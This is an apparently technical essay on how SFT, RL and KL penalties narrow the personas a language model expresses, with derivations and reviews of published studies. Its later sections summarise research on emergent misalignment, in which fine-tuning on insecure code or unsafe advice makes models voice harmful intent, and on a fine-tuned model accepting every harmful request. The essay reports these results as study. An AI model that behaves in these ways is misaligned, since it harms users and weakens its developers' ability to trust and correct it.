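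The model can bring this to zero by dropping the campaigner. Dropping him therefore lowers the SFT loss by 0.223 nats, which is exactly the reverse KL penalty for the same change before multiplying by β. If the campaigner wrote 1% of the examples instead, minimizing forward KL would keep him at 1%, whatever his share was after pretraining.

The change of target therefore matters more here than the direction of KL. Pretraining fits the writing of millions of people, while Think's SFT fits the output of two models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had already been through SFT and RL, and a student can't learn a persona from R1's text if R1 no longer writes in it. Even a student that fit both models' output perfectly would learn only the narrow range of personas in that output.

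Karouzos and colleagues offer much the same explanation. This explanation also fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3's SFT data were more politically one-sided than its pretraining data. A model that faithfully reproduced each dataset in turn would become more one-sided during SFT, even if training didn't favor one mode over another.

Text-davinci-002 is another example, because OpenAI trained it on samples that people had rated highly. Those ratings filtered the samples before training, and the model picked up the filter's effect by imitating what remained, with no RL and no KL penalty.

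### Why small leads grow during RL

RL has its own narrowing mechanism, even when the reward is neutral. In a basic update, the policy samples a batch of responses to a prompt and the reward function scores them. Each sampled response then becomes more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the batch average. The probability of an unsampled response changes only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to 1 and all responses share the network's parameters.

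Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and everything else is an error. In the simplest possible policy, each of the three options has one adjustable number, z, and a softmax turns the three numbers into probabilities. If option k has probability p_k and reward r_k, and the average reward is r̄, the average update is

$$\Delta z_k\;\propto\;p_k\,(r_k-\bar r).$$

The factor p_k is there because the policy reinforces an option only when it samples it. Both correct answers earn 1. If q is the probability of an error, the average reward is 1 − q, and subtracting the update for B from the update for A gives

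$$\Delta\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\;\propto\;q\,(p_A-p_B).$$

Whichever correct answer is more common gains on the other, although the two earn the same reward. Following these average updates in small steps, from a start of 45% A, 25% B and 30% errors, gives the following path:

| Errors | Answer A | Answer B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 25% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 84% | 15% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 6% | 15 |

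The optimal policy under a KL penalty would keep the odds at 1.8, because the rewards are equal. This policy has learned to avoid errors, as the reward encouraged, but it has also lost most of the probability it gave to answer B, without any incentive to do so.

If answers A and B are equally likely, sixteen draws will split evenly only about one time in five. An early batch therefore usually reinforces one answer more than the other by chance, making that answer more likely to appear in the next batch.

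Once the odds have shifted, a KL penalty gives answer B a small bonus. When errors are down to 1%, B's bonus relative to A is 0.055 at β = 0.05, which is more than the advantage of 0.01 that any correct answer still earns, so the odds move back toward 1.8. At β = 0.001 the bonus is only 0.0011, and A's lead keeps growing for a while. The penalty would eventually restore the original odds, but a training run may end long before that.

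This example, with its three adjustable numbers, shows that a policy can collapse among tied answers even when the objective doesn't prefer any of them. It doesn't show how fast a real model would collapse, since a large network is more complicated and the size of the effect depends on how the policy is parameterized. Different updates can even leave the odds between tied answers unchanged on average.

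### Answering "1" or "2"

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case similar to this example on a real model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the run with several random seeds and several values of β, mostly between 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured.

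When rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds at every β, so how far a policy that always answers "1" is from optimal depends on those odds. It would be far from optimal if the base model answered "1" 60% of the time, but almost exactly optimal if the base model did so 99.9% of the time. Odds as lopsided as 99.9% are possible, given how often the instruction-tuned models described earlier repeated a single option.

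The optimal policy never favors the initially less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so the runs that settled on "2" can't have reached it, whatever the starting odds were. Runs from the same model also ended on different answers, which suggests that chance in the sampling played a part. In the runs that settled on "1", the starting odds and the growth of early leads both favored that answer, so their effects can't be separated using the final answers alone.

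### After the policy is always right

In the three-option example, the average update shrinks as errors disappear. If the training code subtracts the average reward of a batch, a batch of correct responses produces no update. But some algorithms don't subtract it, so they keep reinforcing every correct response.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a network of points, with a reward of 1 for any valid path and 0 otherwise. Most pairs of points have several valid paths, so a policy can always be right and still vary its answers. The analysis shows that without a KL term, the variety of the policy's paths falls as training reaches 100% accuracy on the training problems, and keeps falling afterwards.

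One of their theorems helps explain this. With these rewards and no KL term, the RL loss in each round is identical to the SFT loss on the correct paths the policy has just generated. The policy is therefore trained to imitate its own correct outputs, much as text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate highly rated samples.

A policy trained repeatedly on its own answers loses variety through sampling error alone. Suppose that in each round a policy writes 64 correct answers and then adjusts itself to match their proportions exactly. An answer with a 2% share has a 27% chance of being absent from the 64, and an absent answer never returns. The probability that two random answers differ falls on average by one part in 64 per round, so it halves about every 44 rounds. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. Real updates move only part of the way toward each batch, which makes the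 drift much slower, but the reward does not reverse it.

Wang and colleagues also show that a KL penalty helps preserve variety but somewhat reduces accuracy, because it pulls the policy toward a base model that makes mistakes. Their proofs assume that the next step depends only on the current point and the destination, and their main experiments use a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 points. These results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a large model.

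### Less forgetting, fewer voices

Other research seems to suggest the opposite. Two 2025 papers, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, found that models trained on a new task with RL forget less of what they could do before than models trained on it with SFT. If RL only narrowed models, we would expect the RL-trained models to forget more.

In SFT, the model trains on text written by somebody else, some of which it finds very unlikely. When a token has a probability of 0.001, a step to make it likelier pushes its logit with a strength of 1 − 0.001, nearly the maximum. In RL, the model trains on its own samples, most of which it already finds likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1 before the reward scales it. RL therefore tends to reach a solution to the new task that is close to the model's existing behavior, while SFT pulls the model toward the examples however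 far away they are. *RL's Razor* links the amount of forgetting to how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL on the new task.

A mode-seeking update can also leave other modes unchanged. Suppose a model has one cluster of outputs for an old skill and another that can move to cover a new skill. RL samples near the second cluster, reinforces whatever scores well and gradually shifts that cluster. It can do this without spreading the old cluster toward the new task, as a mass-covering fit would if the new data lay between the two. The two-Gaussian simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, described earlier, is an example. Chen and colleagues attribute RL's advantage in real models to training on the policy's own samples, not to the KL penalty.

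These findings are compatible with a loss of personas, because a model can pass a test of forgetting by giving one good answer to an old task. Measuring variety means counting how many different answers the model gives to the same prompt. A model could keep all its knowledge of history, chemistry and French and still answer every question about the ring road as the traffic engineer.

Personas also compete for probability in a way that old and new skills usually don't. Skills tend to involve different prompts, so a model can improve at algebra without taking probability away from its French. Personas that answer the same prompt share a total of 100%, so any probability the engineer gains must come from the campaigner and the other personas. Shared parameters blur this distinction but don't remove it.

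Staying close to the starting model therefore does little to protect a minority persona. By the earlier calculation, dropping a persona with a 10% share moves the policy only 0.105 nats in reverse KL, so RL can reach a high reward while staying close to the starting model and still lose the persona.

### Training without the penalty

No good count exists of how many developers now leave out the KL penalty, but leaving it out is common in RL with checkable rewards. OLMo 3's RL stages didn't use one, and Lambert's examples, mentioned earlier, include several other recent models that didn't either. In these models, the penalty can't have caused or slowed any loss of variety during RL.

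Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL without a KL penalty lets the policy find modes that SFT and DPO had suppressed, and they list removing the penalty among the changes that might leave a finished model more varied. Think regained 4 points during RL, but Instruct lost 5 under the same method, and both ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety. RL-Zero kept far more, but it also skipped SFT and DPO, so its result doesn't show that the missing penalty made the difference.

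Testing this would take two RL runs with the same starting checkpoint, prompts and rewards, differing only in β. Wang and colleagues' analysis predicts more variety and somewhat lower accuracy in the run with the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues varied β in their "1" or "2" task, where a penalty of ordinary strength rarely prevented collapse. A stronger penalty might prevent collapse more often, but it would hold the policy to the persona weights left by SFT. In Think, SFT had already removed 62% of the variety before RL began.

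## Whether a dropped persona is gone or only silent

The OLMo 3 results show what a model writes when the prompt doesn't specify a point of view. A model that answers every such prompt as the traffic engineer may still write as the residents' campaigner when a user asks it to. Even if it can't, it may still be able to tell which of two letters to the council the campaigner wrote.

Default collapse means that a persona's mixture weight w_i(x) is near zero on neutral prompts. Loss of steerability means that it stays near zero even when the prompt asks for the persona. Recognition doesn't involve the weight, because a model can judge whether a text fits a persona without writing as that persona.

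If no training prompt includes a request for the campaigner persona, J does not reward a worse impression of him. If the model still becomes harder to steer into that persona, the cause must be training on other prompts, which changes the shared parameters.

### Training toward one side of a value question

Dierking and colleagues tested for this damage with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the two answers represent opposite poles of a dimension. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model toward each pole, for twelve runs per setting. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third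 of the rest.

They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. The training questions were all multiple choice and never mentioned a perspective. Three kinds of test prompt followed:

- A neutral prompt asks the question and nothing more.
- A steering prompt describes one pole and tells the model to answer by it, even against its own recommendation.
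- A recognition prompt gives the same description and asks which of the two answers expresses it.

A question counts as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model gets it right for both poles. A model that always picks the same answer therefore scores zero, and one that guesses scores about 25%.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on questions it was not trained on. The last column shows the results of a repair the researchers tried afterwards. For the free-text rows, they removed the answer options and had another language model rate each written answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

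| | Before training | After SFT toward one pole | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: leans to the trained pole by default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows the requested pole | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The starting default is 50% because every dimension has one run in each direction. Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 updates. The models had learned a preference for a value, and it carried over to work and family, subjects absent from training. On those subjects, the final models picked the trained pole 99% of the time and were steerable on about 1% of questions.

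The RLHF runs add the penalty. Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty strength, so their range of 5 to 1,000 corresponds to strengths from 0.2 down to 0.001. When the simulated annotators all preferred one pole, the trained models picked it by default this often:

| Penalty strength β | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
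| Picks the rewarded pole | 52% | 57% | 69% | 90% | 91% | 96% | 86% | 92% |

This is roughly what the optimal policy would do. The median reward gap between the two answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, depending on the reward model. At β = 0.2, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by 4.5, which is often too little to overturn the model's original preference. At β = 0.02, the same gap multiplies them by more than 3 million. These runs computed the average reward exactly over the two answers instead of sampling responses, so unlucky samples can't have caused the collapse.

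Disagreement among the annotators gave limited protection. When the researchers flipped the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions, the default at β = 0.001 was still 93%, because the reward models matched the majority preference on at least 83% of questions in every dimension. With 45% of the answers flipped, the default was 70%.

On multiple-choice questions, steerability and recognition declined over training at every penalty strength, and faster when the penalty was weak. Under DPO, both measures also declined more with a weaker penalty, falling below 25% at β = 0.05 but staying above 80% at β = 2.

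The free-text answers don't fit this pattern. Under RLHF, free-text steerability fell with longer training regardless of the penalty, and it ended lower at β = 0.1 (4.31) than at β = 0.001 (5.38). One possible reason is that the penalty in these runs compared only the relative probabilities of the two answers, so it did not constrain the model's other outputs. At β = 0.1, the total probability on the two answer letters fell from over 0.9 to 0.13, and the judge rejected 31% of the free-text answers as malformed. Some of the lost steerability at β = 0.1 may therefore be due to general damage to the model.

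### Unable or unwilling

When a steering prompt fails to change a model's answer, the model may have lost the ability to recognise which answer the other side would give, or it may still recognise that answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the answer. In a small share of cases, it recognised the answer but didn't choose it.

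They then trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles (the repair in the table). After a few updates, steerability was above its original level. The models again expressed the opposing view when asked, but still picked the trained pole by default 90% of the time.

The quick recovery suggests that the models had not fully lost the opposing view, but it's weaker evidence about recognition than it looks. Recognition and steering prompts share most of their wording, so practice at matching answers to a description could help with both, as the researchers acknowledge. The 11% recognition score is also below chance, which means that the collapsed models mostly named the same answer for both descriptions. Models that had only learned to choose the trained answer, whatever the question, would do the same without having forgotten anything.

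The free-text answers also suggest a habit. When the final SFT models were told to argue for the opposing pole, their answers still favored it, averaging 5.12, although the models almost never chose its option from a list.

For a smaller replication, the researchers took 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposite majorities. When they trained Llama-3.1 toward one group, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the fall in steerability. Training on recognition still raised steerability to 66%.

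In seven of the twelve repaired models, the two answer letters had a combined probability below 20%, so the multiple-choice scores reflect only a small part of what those models would write. One model's default also fell to 35%, so it lost the preference it had learned. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

### Playing a character when the reward ignores it

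CDEval training rewards one side and penalises the other, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics does neither, because the program checks only the answer. The pass/fail formula predicts that personas which are often right gain weight, but it doesn't predict how the model will respond when a user asks for a pirate.

Oh and colleagues measured sensitivity to personas with a persona stability score, the accuracy under the worst persona prompt divided by the accuracy under the best. They first compared released models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, under 16 personas. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36% when prompted to act as a dumb person, compared with about 44% under most other personas. Qwen3-32B, whose training included RLVR, still scored 82% with the same prompt. This could be interpreted as robustness or as a failure to adopt the persona.

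The researchers asked both models to solve the problems as a kindergartener would, and a third model judged whose answers sounded more like a kindergartener's. The judge chose Llama in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen in 33.0%, with the rest tied. The researchers took this as a sign that RLVR weakens role-play. But the two models differ in family, size, pretraining data and every stage of post-training. Qwen also solves nearly twice as many of the problems, and a judge could reasonably rate correct answers as less like a kindergartener's.

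Their controlled experiment is better evidence. In every run, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their own method, PerMix-RLVR, pairs each training problem with a persona drawn at random from a pool and still rewards only the right answer. They kept the test personas out of the pool and measured role-play with PersonaGym, a benchmark in which language models rate how well answers fit an assigned character. Its consistency task checks whether the model keeps up the identity, and its linguistic habits task whether the wording suits the character.

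| Training | MATH500, worst and best persona | Stability score | Consistency | Linguistic habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6%, 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| SFT | 30.3%, 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| SFT on answers rewritten in character | 24.8%, 41.2% | 0.591 | 3.31 | 2.25 |
| RLVR | 34.0%, 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0%, 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 | 2.44 |

RLVR lowered consistency by only 0.13, or about 4%, from 3.19 to 3.06. All the published PersonaGym scores are multiples of 1/32, which fits 16 personas rated by two judges in whole numbers. If that is how they were scored, the drop is four points spread over 32 ratings, and one judge being lenient on a few characters could reverse it. The average score over all five PersonaGym tasks rose slightly under RLVR, from 2.76 to 2.79. The drop in linguistic habits, from 2.44 to 2.13, is larger and closer to what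 one would expect if training for correct answers flattens a character's voice, but it comes from one benchmark with no error bars.

SFT on the standard GSM8K solutions did more harm, lowering consistency by 0.66. Its high stability score does not make up for this, because the score comes mostly from the best personas getting worse. This agrees with the OLMo 3 comparison, where imitating a narrow set of examples removed more variety than RL did.

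PerMix-RLVR gained 0.22 in consistency over the starting model, or seven points if the same arithmetic holds, although no part of the reward concerns role-play. Treating the model as a mixture of personas suggests why adding persona prompts to training might help. When the prompt asks for a pirate, the reference model mostly answers as a pirate, so most of the correct answers that training can reinforce are in the pirate persona. The KL penalty now also applies to these prompts, where it discourages a return to the ordinary assistant. Oh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that training with varied personas exposes the model to styles it would otherwise encounter only in use.

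### Traits in the network's activations

All of these tests rely on outputs, so they may miss traits that no test prompt brings out. Researchers can also look for these traits in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did this for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous, following a 2025 method by Runjin Chen and colleagues. The model writes some passages that show the trait and some that show its opposite, and the researchers average the activations over each set. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector. The researchers then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait.

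They applied the method to 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints couldn't write text coherent enough to extract a vector from, so the traits may have formed sooner. Humour appeared much later than evil and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from those early checkpoints still brought out their traits in the finished Instruct model, after trillions more tokens of pretraining and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining vector for the same trait, but two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. If post-training had erased the traits, steering with the old vectors shouldn't have brought them out.

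Post-training did change how strongly the model responded to the vectors. SFT weakened only the effect of the impolite vector, as one might expect from training on polite examples. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell at DPO, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. Karouzos and colleagues instead found that most of the loss of variety occurred at SFT, but the two studies measure different things, since a model can stop producing a kind of answer at one stage and become harder to push toward it at another.

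The pattern mostly held on a second model, Apertus-8B, but not for evil, the trait that matters most for safety. Evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the Instruct version. The evil persona may have been erased, or its direction may have moved during pretraining.

Persona vectors are limited evidence about personas. They represent single traits such as sycophancy, while a persona such as a residents' campaigner has opinions, a history and a way of arguing. Steering also produces activations that wouldn't otherwise occur, so success shows that the network can express the trait, not how likely it is to do so. The effects are modest too. In one test on base-model text, the evil vector raised the average score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100.

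*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides some evidence about whole characters. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then read each summary, either as one of the characters or as the plain Assistant, and answered whether it had written it. Characters claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and no other character claimed a character's summaries more readily than their author did. So after full post-training, this model could still write as all 22 characters and usually recognise their writing.

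The Assistant claimed to have written 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. The further a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that character's work (a correlation of −0.88). The more distinctive characters were more likely to claim a text the less surprising they found it relative to the Assistant, and this difference predicted their claims well. When G. replaced the Assistant with each of the other characters in this comparison, none predicted claims as well across the distinctive group. G. suggests that a model playing a pirate in effect compares how likely the pirate and the Assistant are to have written the text.

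In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), as G. describes it, Christina Lu and colleagues also studied activations. They compared the directions that represent many personas in instruction-tuned models, and they named the direction that accounts for most of the differences among them the assistant axis. On this picture, post-training makes the Assistant the model's default position and leaves the other characters at various distances from it.

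However, the pirate is an easy case, because pirates are common in the pretraining data and a model needs to know little about them to write a sentence of pirate talk. G.'s evidence is also correlational, and the study doesn't test whether the base model played the same characters better.

### Bringing a suppressed persona back

If a persona is only silent, a small amount of training should be able to bring it back whole, including habits that the training examples never showed. This seems to have happened when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it also began expressing a wish to harm people. Their result is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

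According to the persona account, the base model could already write as malicious people, post-training made those personas rare, and fine-tuning on the insecure code made them more likely again. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, for the view that personas explain the effect.

To test how far the bad behaviour spreads, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then counted unsafe answers on subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. They did the same for flattery, training on legal or medical questions.

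The rates on the two subjects followed a simple rule. If each rate is first converted with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve (the probit transform), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate elsewhere})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate on the training subject}),$$

with roughly the same a and b for models from different families. To see what the slope b does, suppose that a is zero. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would then do so on 74% of home-repair questions at a slope of 0.63, and on 64% at a slope of 0.37.

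Those two slopes come from models in which Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers or only the last three. Training only late layers let a model learn the bad medical advice with less spread to other subjects, but flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. Weight decay and low-rank updates, two standard ways of limiting how much a model changes, barely altered the slope and reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. The researchers did not vary the KL penalty in these comparisons.

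A shared line across model families fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a persona that all these models learned from similar pretraining data, but it doesn't prove that idea. The researchers borrowed the method from work on image and text classifiers, whose accuracy on new data follows the same kind of line with no personas involved. The lines also predicted unsafe answers only moderately well in models that weren't used to fit them, with a median R² of 0.67, compared with 0.94 for flattery.

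A prompt can bring a suppressed persona back without further training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, which refused all of them by default but accepted 76.1% when a system prompt told it to comply. After fine-tuning, the model accepted every request by default, but an instruction to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%.

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied when a behaviour learned under one persona spreads to others. They were partly following up OpenAI's April 2026 report that rewarding creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona had led a chatbot to bring up goblins in other conversations. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the model with no system prompt, the further the behaviour spread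 (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). A behaviour learned as "a helpful assistant" therefore tends to show up everywhere, while one learned as a more distant character tends to stay with that character.

The researchers' explanation is that all personas share a default one, and that training near the default changes the shared part. In support of this, they first trained the model to answer as one character, the Playful Mentor, in the same way as it did with no system prompt, and behaviours it later learned under that character spread more widely. A penalty can also limit the spread. When they added a forward KL term that kept the model close to its original answers without a system prompt, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B, while the rate under the training prompt held up, at 61.0% compared with 56.0%.

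A revived persona need not take over the whole model. It can be common under one system prompt but absent under the default, so a developer who tests only the default would miss it.

### How far low probability is from erasure

In the three-persona example, the satirist ended with a share of 10⁻¹² at β = 0.02. A system that wrote a thousand responses a second to a neutral prompt would need about 32 years, on average, to produce one from the satirist.

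RL on those prompts wouldn't sample the satirist either, so a later reward for satire would have no satirical responses to reinforce. Satire would become more likely only if it shared enough with the surviving responses that reinforcing them also raised its probability.

A prompt is different because it changes the personas' weights before the model has to sample anything. The campaigner was a hundred times more likely than the engineer to open with "Those of us who live beside it". In a mixture that updates by Bayes' rule, six independent cues of that strength multiply the odds by 10¹², enough to give the satirist as much weight as the analyst. A persona with a weight of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the prompt.

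Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples has an even stronger effect, because its gradients are largest on text to which the model assigns low probability. A persona so rare that RL seldom samples it therefore gets a large gradient under SFT.

Real networks behave differently from the mixture, as Dierking and colleagues' collapsed models show. The researchers spelled out the opposing view in a prompt and told the models to follow it, which is about as strong a cue as a user could give, but the multiple-choice answers hardly changed. The view survived in the sense that a few updates of further training restored it, but a user couldn't have brought it back with a prompt alone. A persona can therefore remain in the network yet be recoverable only by someone able to train the model.

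To distinguish that last group from true erasure, researchers would need to compare the collapsed model with one that never had the persona. If the collapsed model relearns the persona from far fewer examples, some of it was left. None of these studies ran that test. They also chose personas that are easy to name and common in the pretraining data, such as villains, flatterers and pirates. A rarer persona, such as a campaigner whose views came from a few hundred local newsletters, may have been represented much more weakly in the network to begin with, and researchers would have to think of prompting for it.

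## Forward KL and other ways to keep more personas

Dierking and colleagues tried recognition training as a repair. The models could then give the opposing view again when a prompt asked for it, but they still gave the trained view by default. To keep several personas in the default answers, developers have to change the training objective. An obvious first change is to replace the reverse KL penalty with forward KL, because forward KL grows without limit as a persona's probability approaches zero.

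### The optimum under a forward penalty

The optimal policy given earlier for a forward penalty comes from replacing the penalty in J with β KL(π_ref‖π). Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)+\beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ln\pi(y).$$

The probabilities have to sum to 1, so subtract Λ(Σπ(y) − 1), where Λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative for each response to zero:

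$$r(y)+\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-\Lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)} .$$

Λ must be larger than the highest reward, since otherwise some probability would be negative or infinite. There is no general formula for Λ, but it's easy to find numerically because the total probability falls steadily as Λ rises. For the analyst, teacher and satirist at β = 0.1, the condition is

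$$\frac{0.070}{\Lambda-1.0}+\frac{0.025}{\Lambda-0.9}+\frac{0.005}{\Lambda-0.5}=1,$$

which holds at Λ ≈ 1.082. The three terms are the shares from the earlier comparison, 85.4%, 13.7% and 0.86%. At β = 0.02, Λ is about 1.015.

At β = 0.02, the satirist produces 0.19% of responses under the forward optimum, so a batch of 512 has a 63% chance of including at least one. At β = 0.001, its share is still one response in 10,000, compared with about one in 10²¹⁸ under the reverse optimum.

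Even under the forward penalty, the analyst writes 99.7% of responses at β = 0.001, so someone who asks a question once will almost certainly get the analyst's response. If two personas earn the same reward, their denominators are equal, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, just as they do under the reverse penalty. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the forward-penalty target may not be mass-covering.

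The forward penalty is also poor at keeping out degenerate text, which is one of the main purposes of a penalty. Suppose a flawed reward model gives 1.2 to a garbled string that the reference model writes once in a billion responses. At β = 0.1, the reverse optimum writes the string about once in 100 million responses, while the forward optimum writes it 56% of the time. The forward penalty on this policy is only 0.086 units of reward, because the three personas have all shrunk but none has vanished. The reverse penalty on the same policy would be about 1.1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove a limiting case, in which the reference model could never write the response. If that response scores higher than everything the reference model could write, the forward optimum may give it positive probability.

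### A moving target

SFT is a forward-KL fit with a fixed target, the training data. One might expect RL with a forward penalty to work the same way, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't. When the policy is fitted to a target h, the derivative for response y is h(y)/π(y). In the penalised objective, it is r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y). For the two to agree up to a constant c, the target would have to be

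$$h(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\big(r(y)+c\big)\,\pi(y),$$

which contains the policy itself. The supposed target therefore changes with every update, unless all rewards are equal.

A real forward-KL fit to the standard optimal policy would require SFT on samples from that policy. Nobody can draw such samples directly, but some methods approximate this by sampling many responses, keeping the high-scoring ones and fine-tuning on them. Even a perfect fit would leave the satirist with a share of only 10⁻¹², the same as in the target.

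What a forward penalty does offer is a pull on personas that have nearly gone. Give each persona i one adjustable number, and let p_i be its share in the policy and w_i its prior weight. The penalties add these terms to the update for persona i:

$$\text{forward: }\ \beta\,(w_i-p_i),\qquad \text{reverse: }\ -\beta\,p_i\Big[\ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,w)\Big].$$

As the satirist's share approaches zero, the reverse term approaches zero too. The forward term approaches β × 0.05, or 0.001 at β = 0.02, and keeps pushing that share up because it averages over the reference model's responses, which still include satire. To get the full benefit, developers have to sample from the reference model during training, but an ordinary RL loop samples only from the policy.

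### When the code applies a different penalty

Some training code already applies something close to a forward penalty, apparently by accident. The problem lies in how the code estimates the KL from sampled responses. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), the two common estimates are

$$\text{K1}=-\ln\rho,\qquad \text{K3}=\rho-1-\ln\rho .$$

Both estimators average to the reverse KL, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

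Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the second option generally gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes the KL in two ways, through the log-ratio of each response and through which responses the policy samples. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first. With K1, what remains is the average of ∇ln π, which is zero, so the penalty does nothing except add noise. With K3, there is also a term −ρ∇ln π. Averaging over the policy's samples with weight ρ is equivalent to averaging over the reference model's samples, so

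$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\,\text{K3}\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO, the RL algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, adds K3 to the loss. Tang and Munos also name two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, that the problem might affect. They call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" KL, though it is usually called the forward KL, so their statement that the common estimator minimises reverse KL is easy to misread.

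They consider this a bug, although other researchers have described it as a design choice. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, the policy trained with K3 in the loss converged to the forward-penalty optimum, with Λ − r in the denominator, instead of the intended one. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on mathematics at β = 0.001, reward rose with KL in much the same way under either version, probably because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. The difference mattered much more when an 8B model learned to imitate a 70B one. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL between them, while K3 in the loss did little to reduce it.

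Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with all four combinations of estimate and placement:

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
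| K3 | Loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

K1 in the reward gave better accuracy than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, a subject absent from training. For Llama the gains were about 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend the correct gradient as the default. They didn't measure variety, so their results don't show whether the accidental forward penalty preserves any personas.

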